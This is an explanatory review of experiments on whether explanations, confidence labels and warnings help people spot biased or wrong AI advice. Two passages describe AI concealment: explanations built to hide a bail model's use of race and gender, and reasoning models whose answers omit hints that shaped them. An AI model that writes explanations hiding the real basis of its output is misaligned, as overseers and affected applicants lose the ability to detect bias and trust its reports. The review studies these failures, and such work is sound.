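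All participants first judged ten borrowers with the model's help. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay, so women's approval rate was two thirds of men's. More than half the participants also saw a bar chart of how each fact had affected the prediction. The researchers then told everyone about the bias and explained that US guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Some participants whose model used colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more borrowers.

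The table shows the statistically significant effects. Decisions count as more equal if participants approved women at a rate closer to men's.

| Change | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | More people saw unfairness, but decisions became less equal | Decisions became less equal |
| Bias disclosed, without explanations | None | None |
| Bias and college link disclosed, without explanations | Not tested | More people saw unfairness |
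| Bias disclosed, with explanations | More women approved, but no clear change in equality | More people saw unfairness, and decisions became more equal |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanations | Not tested | More people saw unfairness, and decisions became more equal |

The first row is the most worrying. People who saw a chart approved fewer women than people who saw no chart, whether it listed gender or colleges, but they noticed the unfairness only when it listed gender. Some participants who saw the charts even counted a women's college against a borrower, as the model did. One wrote of a borrower from such a college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

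Explanations may have given people a reason to accept the biased predictions. But the researchers estimated that explanations also made decisions more accurate, because women in this invented data were less likely to repay. Participants who approved more women to equalize approval rates would often have been wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people move towards equal approval rates than about whether they can correct a model that underestimates women.

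The disclosures worked best when combined with explanations. A person who knows that the model favours men and that Bryn Mawr is a women's college can see from the chart when the college has counted against a borrower. Someone who knows only that the model favours men may suspect bias but be unable to find it. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the prediction was discriminatory.

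Everyone received a disclosure, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of practice. Participants had also just answered a question about whether the system was fair to both genders, which might have made them look for bias. These influences probably don't explain the whole change, because people without explanations had the same practice and question, and the bias disclosure had no significant effect on them.

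Even so, people who had both explanations and disclosures made decisions that were no more equal than those of people who had neither, though they recognised the bias more often. The disclosures seem mainly to have offset the harm the explanations had done. Not everyone took them as a reason for caution. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Self-reported trust changed little. When the model used gender, explanations made people less likely to say that it worked well but had no significant effect on their other trust ratings. When the model used colleges, trust fell mainly after people learned about both the bias and the link between colleges and gender; seeing the college on the chart was not enough to lower it.

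### The same advice with different reasons

An explanation that points to gender may make people suspicious of a model without helping them correct it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this by giving people the same advice with different explanations. Their 600 participants read 14 short biographies, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and earned a bonus for every right answer.

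The researchers trained two models, one that could use only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another that used words associated with gender, including "husband", "wife" and pronouns. They then picked biographies for which both models made the same recommendation. One group of participants saw the job words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw the recommendations without highlights. The highlights were faithful because they came from simple models that did use those words.

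Eight of the 14 recommendations were right. The other six followed gender stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 for people who saw job words highlighted. They also overrode more of its recommendations. Among everyone who saw highlights, those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%.

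But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words and 56.9% with job words, and these differences were not significant. The design made it hard to do better, because six of the 12 recommendations that fitted the stereotype were right. Learning that the model relied on gender gave people a reason to doubt all 12 but no way to tell which were wrong, just as the snow in the husky experiment couldn't show which "wolf" was really a husky.

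The explanations did change how the mistakes were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 points to 9.7, because people made the mistake less often about women and more often about men. Highlighting job words widened it. A bank that looked only at the gap between men's and women's error rates would conclude that highlighting gendered words had made its staff better at correcting the model, even though they were making about as many mistakes as before.

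Whether people were right to rate one model as fairer is debatable. They were if fairness means judging people by relevant facts. But the two models gave the same answers for all 14 people, so they deserved the same rating if fairness means making similar mistakes about men and women. The job words contained nothing false, but they hid this second kind of unfairness. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models that ignored pronouns and other explicit signs of gender still made more mistakes about women in male-dominated occupations.

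An explanation could also make people distrust a fair model. Suppose women repay loans more often than men with the same income and debts. A model without data on applicants' sex would underrate the women, and adding that data could correct this. But a loan officer who saw sex listed in the explanation might then distrust the fairer model. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people object less to the use of sensitive information when they learn that it makes a model more accurate or evens out its errors.

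### Doctors and highlighted bones

These participants were lay people, and experts might make better use of an explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

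Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

When the model based its answer on the patient's age, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

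| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured against an accuracy of 73% without AI. Most of the harm from the biased models came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. Heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss 2.7 points larger to one 7.2 points smaller. The trial therefore didn't establish that heatmaps help. They may recover more than half of the lost accuracy, but the trial rules out a full recovery, which one would hope for from an explanation that makes the fault obvious.

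Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features it used there. To recognise bias, a clinician who sees a bright patch over the collarbone has to infer that the model is using bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model is treating age as a sign of pneumonia. She might just as easily conclude that the heatmap is imprecise. Kaufman and colleagues' charts included the word "sex", which made such inferences unnecessary.

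The trial measured accuracy rather than trust, and the biased models were also often wrong. So the trial can't show whether clinicians missed the bias or noticed something odd but followed the advice anyway.

### Telling people directly that the AI is biased

Explanations could state how biased the system is, so that people don't have to work it out themselves. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that does this. A red line showed how strongly the AI was biased and against which ethnic group, and bars showed how much each fact about a prisoner contributed to the bias.

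The 48 participants, none of them experts, decided whether to grant parole. They did this in varying order without help, with an AI's recommendations, and with both recommendations and bias charts. The profiles came from real criminal records, but the researchers rearranged them so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

The researchers generated the bias charts with random numbers and simulated the recommendations so that the AI favoured no race or sex and was right half the time. A chart warning of strong bias therefore appeared beside unbiased advice. The experiment could test whether warnings change people's decisions, but not whether they help people recognise a biased recommendation.

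Daish and colleagues report that people made significantly fairer decisions with the warnings than alone. The average gap between how often a participant denied parole to Black and white candidates was 27.1 points alone and 14.4 points with the warnings. But people made eight decisions alone and 32 with the warnings, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of which race it favored. Gaps measured this way tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody becomes fairer.

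Someone who tossed a coin to decide parole for four Black and four white candidates might easily deny it to three of one group and one of the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. With 16 candidates in each group, a gap that large would be very unlikely. The last column of the table shows the average gap that coin tosses would produce.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from coin tosses |
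|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With AI and warnings | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The gaps by race are almost exactly what coin tosses would give. Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But on these figures, those differences alone could account for the whole improvement. The experiment provides little evidence that the warnings made anyone fairer, or that participants were biased to begin with.

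There is no sign in the other results that people used the warnings to tell good advice from bad. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without warnings and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not significant. They rated the system's ease of use at 65 out of 100 with the charts and 73 without them.

### Explanations built to hide bias

All these researchers wanted people to notice the bias, or at least to be able to. A supplier with a biased product might want it to go unnoticed. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked whether an explanation of a model could be accurate enough to pass a check and still mislead people about the model.

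Researchers built a model for bail decisions that openly used race and gender. It had separate rules for African American defendants, one of which classed men who didn't pay rent as risky. The researchers then created an explanation that largely reproduced the model's decisions but left out race and gender. It instead cited factors that experts expect such a model to consider, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

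People with expertise in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing the model's real rules. If 9.8 is a ratio of proportions, no more than about one in ten trusted the model after seeing its real rules, because a proportion can't exceed 100%. The experts could recognise an unacceptable model when they saw how it worked, but this explanation hid the information they needed to do so.

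This is possible because other facts about a person can stand in for race or gender. Suppose that every woman in the bank's files has had a career break and no man has. A model that refuses all women would then make the same decisions as a rule that refuses everyone who has had a career break, so an auditor who compared the two would find a perfect match. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a perfect match doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the model.

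They designed their explanation to deceive, so their experiment shows that explanations can deceive people, but not how often they do. Explanations can also deceive people without anyone intending it. In Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, a program meant for studying explanations produced the false reasons.

### What an explanation needs to expose bias

As with ordinary mistakes, an explanation is evidence of bias only if a fair model would be less likely to produce it. Lakkaraju and Bastani made a biased model's explanation look like one from an acceptable model, so it could not serve as a warning. In practice, a loan officer is likely to detect bias from an explanation only under the following conditions:

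- **The explanation is faithful about what matters.** It has to include the characteristic that disadvantages people, even if it leaves out less important details.
- **She can recognise that characteristic.** The word "sex" is easy to recognise. A college or a career break is useful only if she knows that it is associated with women, and a patch of colour on an X-ray requires still more interpretation.
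- **She has a reason to consider its effect unfair.** Otherwise she may take the explanation as a justification, as some of Goyal and colleagues' participants did with women's colleges.

Comparing similar applicants can help reveal bias, as in Kaufman and colleagues' scenario with a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The bank could do the same by changing "male" to "female" in a file and running the model again. If the recommendation changes, the model is using sex, but it may be biased even if the recommendation stays the same. For example, a model that isn't given applicants' sex will always pass this test, including one that rejects everyone who has taken a career break. To detect that kind of bias, the bank has to compare outcomes for many men and women.

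Once the officer knows about the bias, she still has to decide whom to approve. The uneven model from the start is wrong about 60 of 200 women. Suppose it refuses 120 of them, 60 wrongly and 60 rightly. If an explanation convinces her that the model is biased against women and she approves all 120, she corrects 60 mistakes and makes 60 new ones. The women who would repay get their loans, which may be a good reason to do it, but her decisions about women are no more accurate than the model's. To improve on them, she would need something in each file that separates the 60 women who would repay from the 60 who wouldn't, and knowing that the model used their sex doesn't help her tell them apart.

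## Do the written explanations of language models change the picture?

Feature attributions usually come from a separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, but a language model writes its own justification the same way it writes any other text. It can write one that reads well for almost any answer. If the bank asks why it should refuse an applicant, the model might write that his debts are high for his income, and if the bank asks why it should approve him, the model might write that he has never missed a payment.

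For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) chose 12 hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, including the wrong one. When people saw these explanations without links to sources, they rated how well the text justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a sensible-looking explanation was therefore little evidence that the answer was right.

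A justification also does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, though people often think it does. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies described somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, for instance because it listed steps or cited sources. Four participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea.

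Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a test of 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.5% of cases, but the answer that followed mentioned it in only 28.6%. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. An earlier study by the AI company Anthropic found that even the reasoning mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. A model could therefore write a memo about an applicant's debts without mentioning that his postcode decided the outcome. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than other language models. One comparison cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that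 they were, but it used only one kind of hint.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Results from experiments with written explanations mostly match the earlier pattern. People accept more of the AI's answers, but there is little sign that they get better at choosing which ones to accept.

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight of the hard questions with help from "Theta", an imaginary language model that was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both, and the rest came alone.

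In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to consider eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and was right about half of them. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

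Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 high-school graduates answers to eight maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that participants could hardly solve themselves. The answers, half of them wrong, came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full reasoning users can read. One of the five groups of participants saw a summary of the reasoning, because that is all many companies show users.

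The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answers. The figures for the trivia questions are averages over answers with and without links. The figures for wrong answers to the exam problems are calculated from the accuracy that Palod and colleagues report.

| Task | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | No explanation | 70.3% | 73.2% |
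| | Explanation | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| Fact-checking | Certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| | Score and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| | Score and reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Exam problems | No explanation | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| | Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

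In the trivia experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong ones by about 7. Because Theta was right only half the time, these effects nearly cancelled out, and people's accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 49.6%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found something similar on a smaller scale. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people became no better at overriding wrong advice.

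Fact-checkers were much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but did about equally well in all three groups. Explanations made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI or trusted it. Warren and colleagues say the documents helped people judge the AI, and suggest that explanations needn't cause overreliance when people have evidence available. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every group had the documents. With about 70 people per group, it could also easily have missed a rise in overreliance as large as the 7 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

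Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against really help them tell the difference. Their figures don't support this contrast. People who read the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted was about 21 points both in this group and in the group that read both sides, compared with about 8 points in the group that saw no explanation. With 25 people per group, even a difference that large could be due to chance. Full reasoning might be more useful than other written explanations because readers can look for a bad step in it, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

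### What readers infer from wording and length

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give. These probabilities can be a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right, but readers normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information readers miss. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

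The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers' confidence did. When one right answer and one wrong answer were paired at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one in 75% to 78% of pairs. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer in only 59% or 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

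Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should if the wording is accurate. Length also mattered. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the bare statements, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with the long explanations (54% of pairs) than with the bare statements (57%).

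The researchers also looked at only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probabilities, with "I am sure" accompanying a high probability, "I am not sure" a low one, and so on. In these cases, readers judged the answers more accurately, but their own choices on the multiple-choice questions were no better. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with numerical confidence scores. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

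### Flaws in the reasoning

An explanation can also contain its own mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice these mistakes when an AI explains a moral judgement. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also made the tone hesitant, neutral or confident with words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely".

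Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

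Park and colleagues emphasise that people often trust a judgement they agree with, however flawed the reasoning. But the flaws did lower trust, by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, and by less than half a point when a step was missing. People were hardly trusting blindly, since average trust was below the middle of the scale even when the reasoning was sound.

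Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who noticed the error reported a trust of 1.99, while those who missed it reported 3.12, almost the same as people who saw sound reasoning. The main weakness was therefore that people failed to notice errors. Most seemed to miss it when a step was left out, although some may have noticed the gap and thought the step too obvious to mention. The experiment probably makes readers look more alert than they usually are, because they answered questions about errors before rating their trust.

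A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. About 50% reported one when the tone was hesitant, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for explanations with missing steps, which suggests that a confident tone also led people to miss real errors.

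Park and colleagues found no clear effect of tone on trust, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' readers became much more confident when a model's text expressed certainty. The results may differ because Steyvers and colleagues asked about a single answer, while Park and colleagues asked about the system's future judgements. An opening such as "I am not sure" is also harder to overlook than a few changed words in a chain of reasoning.

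The moral judgements were a demanding test because nobody could look up the right verdict. Half the verdicts disagreed with the labels in the collection of scenarios the researchers used, but the main figures combine both halves. The figures therefore measure how people reacted to bad reasoning, not whether they accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment links bad reasoning to wrong answers more directly. Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of its 12 explanations for right answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% when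 the explanation was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Evidence that readers can check

Links to sources had a different effect from explanations in the trivia experiment. On average, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 8. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people need something to check the answer against. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers less when an explanation accompanied them. People accepted 68.2% of wrong answers with links alone and 76.9% with both.

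Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a link. When the answer was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% of the time if they had links but didn't click, though people who click may be more careful to begin with. The study's sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas language models sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims or don't exist.

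People consult evidence much more often if it is easy to open. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one.

Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to report using its explanations in their decisions (r = .26), while those who trusted it less tended to report using the evidence (r = −.29). These correlations account for only about 7% and 8% of the variation, and distrust may lead people to the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its correlations, including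 the .43 correlation with following the AI's advice, come from the same 208 people and are not separate evidence.

Evidence in an explanation may also help. In the quiz tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced players worked in teams, gave a first answer, and then saw answers and explanations from two AI systems. Appropriate switching was 12% higher when explanations cited specific clues from the question. The researchers didn't assign the explanations, and they acknowledge that they can't establish what caused the difference. Systems that cited clues may have been better at the game or had easier questions.

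The players also judged explanations by weak signs of quality. GPT-4o, a language model, rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question. This rating alone predicted whether the answer was right with 76% accuracy, but it did little to predict which explanation players would choose. The presence of quotation marks predicted their choice better, with 70% accuracy. When teams revised an answer with the AI's help, they usually relied on agreement between the two systems or on their own knowledge, and only about 4% of these decisions were based mainly on an explanation.

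Making a language model's answers easier to check may change how much people say they trust the model without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a useful change in reliance.

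### When the model is nearly always right

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time, and the models were much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. As Palod and colleagues point out, people who trust every answer from a nearly perfect model will be right most of the time. Someone who follows a model that is right 98% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, compared with 200 for one that is right 80% of the time, though the 20 mistakes are harder to find.

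Suppose the loan officer finds the explanations sensible for 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model she uses. She investigates every recommendation whose explanation looks odd.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 20 |
| Odd explanations to investigate | 220 | 112 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 140 | 14 |
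| Investigations per mistake found | 1.6 | 8 |

When the weaker model gives an odd explanation, she has good reason to overturn its recommendation, even without investigating. The stronger model's explanations are just as informative, but it is wrong so rarely that even its recommendations with odd explanations are right 87.5% of the time. She should therefore follow them unless she has time to look further.

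Explanations may also become less informative if a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. If 60% of the explanations for wrong recommendations looked sensible, she would have to investigate about 13 odd ones for each mistake she found. Park and colleagues' results give some reason to expect more plausible mistakes. Missing steps, which people are worst at noticing, were by far the most common flaw in the reasoning they examined from six models. When the same six models checked reasoning for flaws, they found 70% to 94% of the contradictions, which are easier for people to notice, but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps, so a second model may not solve the problem. None of these experiments compared how well people spot the errors of weaker and stronger models on the same questions, so the claim that errors will become harder to recognise remains an inference.

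People could instead learn how reliable a model is from its record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by having people discuss science and logic questions with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was always right for some people and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. So people relied more on the reliable model when they could see the results, but the arguments alone did not enable them to tell whether a model was reliable.

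Their reliance also tended to start high and fall only after they saw evidence of mistakes. Such evidence is rare when a model is right 98% of the time, and a loan officer seldom learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. Rare mistakes can still be very unfair. With 1,000 applicants, this model would make 20 mistakes. If all of them fell on the 200 women in the group, one woman in ten would get the wrong recommendation, but the officer would see such a case only about once in 50 files.

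## What brings trust closer to reliability?

Besides showing its loan officers explanations, a bank can tell them how sure the model is, make them think before they see a recommendation, warn them about the model's weaknesses, or tell them later which recommendations were right. Researchers have tested all four methods, and most have a clearer effect on how much people rely on a system than on how good their decisions are.

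### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show the loan officer which recommendations to doubt, if the score is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of inaccurate scores. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own.

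The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label fitted the answer on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five. Advice with a fitting label raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points over their first answers, while advice with a misleading label raised it by only 2.

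Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels calibrated and the misleading ones miscalibrated, but even a calibrated system is sometimes right when its confidence is low and wrong when its confidence is high. The contrast in the experiment was more extreme. The fitting labels showed high confidence for every correct answer and low confidence for every wrong one, and the misleading labels did the reverse. Real scores fall in between, so they would probably help less than the fitting labels. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without labels, so it is unclear how much of the 20 points came from the labels and how much from the advice.

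Participants rated advice with misleading labels as slightly less useful (2.09 out of 4, compared with 2.21), and the researchers suggest that people may have sensed the mismatch. If so, it didn't protect them much, since they were much more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the AI's confidence was high.

Zhang and colleagues found that accurate confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the model but didn't improve their decisions, perhaps because people and the model did poorly on the same cases. The puzzles left more room for improvement, since people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of them alone.

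Misleading confidence can also do lasting damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw an AI's answers to 60 questions, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions were about invented facts, so people could not use their own knowledge.

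One group saw reliable confidence scores throughout. Another saw ten questions with reliable scores, then five wrong answers in a row with confidence between 70% and 100%, then reliable scores again. The second group bet less on average (about 5 cents, compared with 7) and judged the AI correctly less often (78% of the time, compared with 89%). Showing five right answers with low confidence instead did less damage.

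Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. One had no clear effect on bets, but three did. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen five judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had seen none (92%), but they bet an average of only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 for those who had seen none. They had relearned how to read the scores but were less willing to act on them. The researchers treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but people could also bet that it was wrong, so a low bet shows doubt about one's own reading of the AI, which is not quite the same as distrust of its answers.

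### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or deliberate pauses to stop themselves from jumping to a diagnosis. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice because they suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead decide how much to trust the AI in general.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI gave good advice 75% of the time. With ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

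- People chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People who had no AI did better, picking the right ingredient 49% of the time.

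Overall accuracy on this choice was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without (56%). Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those questions from about 72% to 67%. People apparently became more selective, resisting much more of the wrong advice while benefiting only a little less from the right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

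Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, and they conclude that people like the most effective designs least. But average trust and liking did not differ significantly between the forcing and ordinary designs, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

The researchers also report that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. These people did improve more at getting both choices right when the AI was wrong, from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. But the two groups improved about equally at choosing which ingredient to remove.

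Making people decide before they see an AI's prediction can also make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted which of 15 Portuguese university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was wrong about four of them. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest made their own choice first. Deciding first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by almost 60%.

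These results may differ because the AIs made different types of error. Buçinca and colleagues' AI failed to recognise an ingredient on the plate, so someone who had already noticed the rice, for example, could see that the AI had missed it. Nothing in a student's file proves that a prediction about the student's future is wrong, so deciding first leaves people with their own view but no evidence to defend it. That would explain why deciding first didn't help, but not why it did harm. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to advice about it.

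This harm did not show up in self-reported trust. Deciding first had no overall effect on trust, and the correlation between trust and how often people agreed with the AI was only 0.25. The effect of explanations on trust depended on when people saw the AI's prediction. With explanations, trust was slightly higher among people who decided first (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.20 without explanations) and slightly lower among people who saw the prediction at once (3.09, compared with 3.25).

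Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people decide before seeing the AI's advice, so their results may not apply to people who see the advice right away.

### Stating the system's limits

A supplier can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with an AI that looks for skin cancer. They registered their hypotheses in advance and separated what people expected of the system from how well they saw it perform.

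The 418 British participants each got one of five introductions, ranging from the shortest, which had no example predictions, to the fullest, which had examples and a warning that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's answer. They then saw the AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions, from one of five sets with different mixes of right and wrong predictions. For each lesion, they saw a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and rated their trust in the prediction.

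The warning changed these ratings slightly compared with the shortest introduction, but it didn't affect every measure of calibration. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and benchmarks such as the AI's accuracy on the lesions that person saw. When people rated their trust case by case, the set of lesions they saw accounted on average for about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction they received beforehand accounted for another 3%. The researchers conclude that the cases people see matter more for calibration than what they learn beforehand.

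Some of this difference would appear even if people's trust didn't respond to the AI's performance. Suppose everyone reports a trust of 70 out of 100 whatever the AI does. If the AI is right about 70% of the lesions in one set and 60% in another, people will look well calibrated on the first set and 10 points too trusting on the second. The sets of lesions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions for about 5%.

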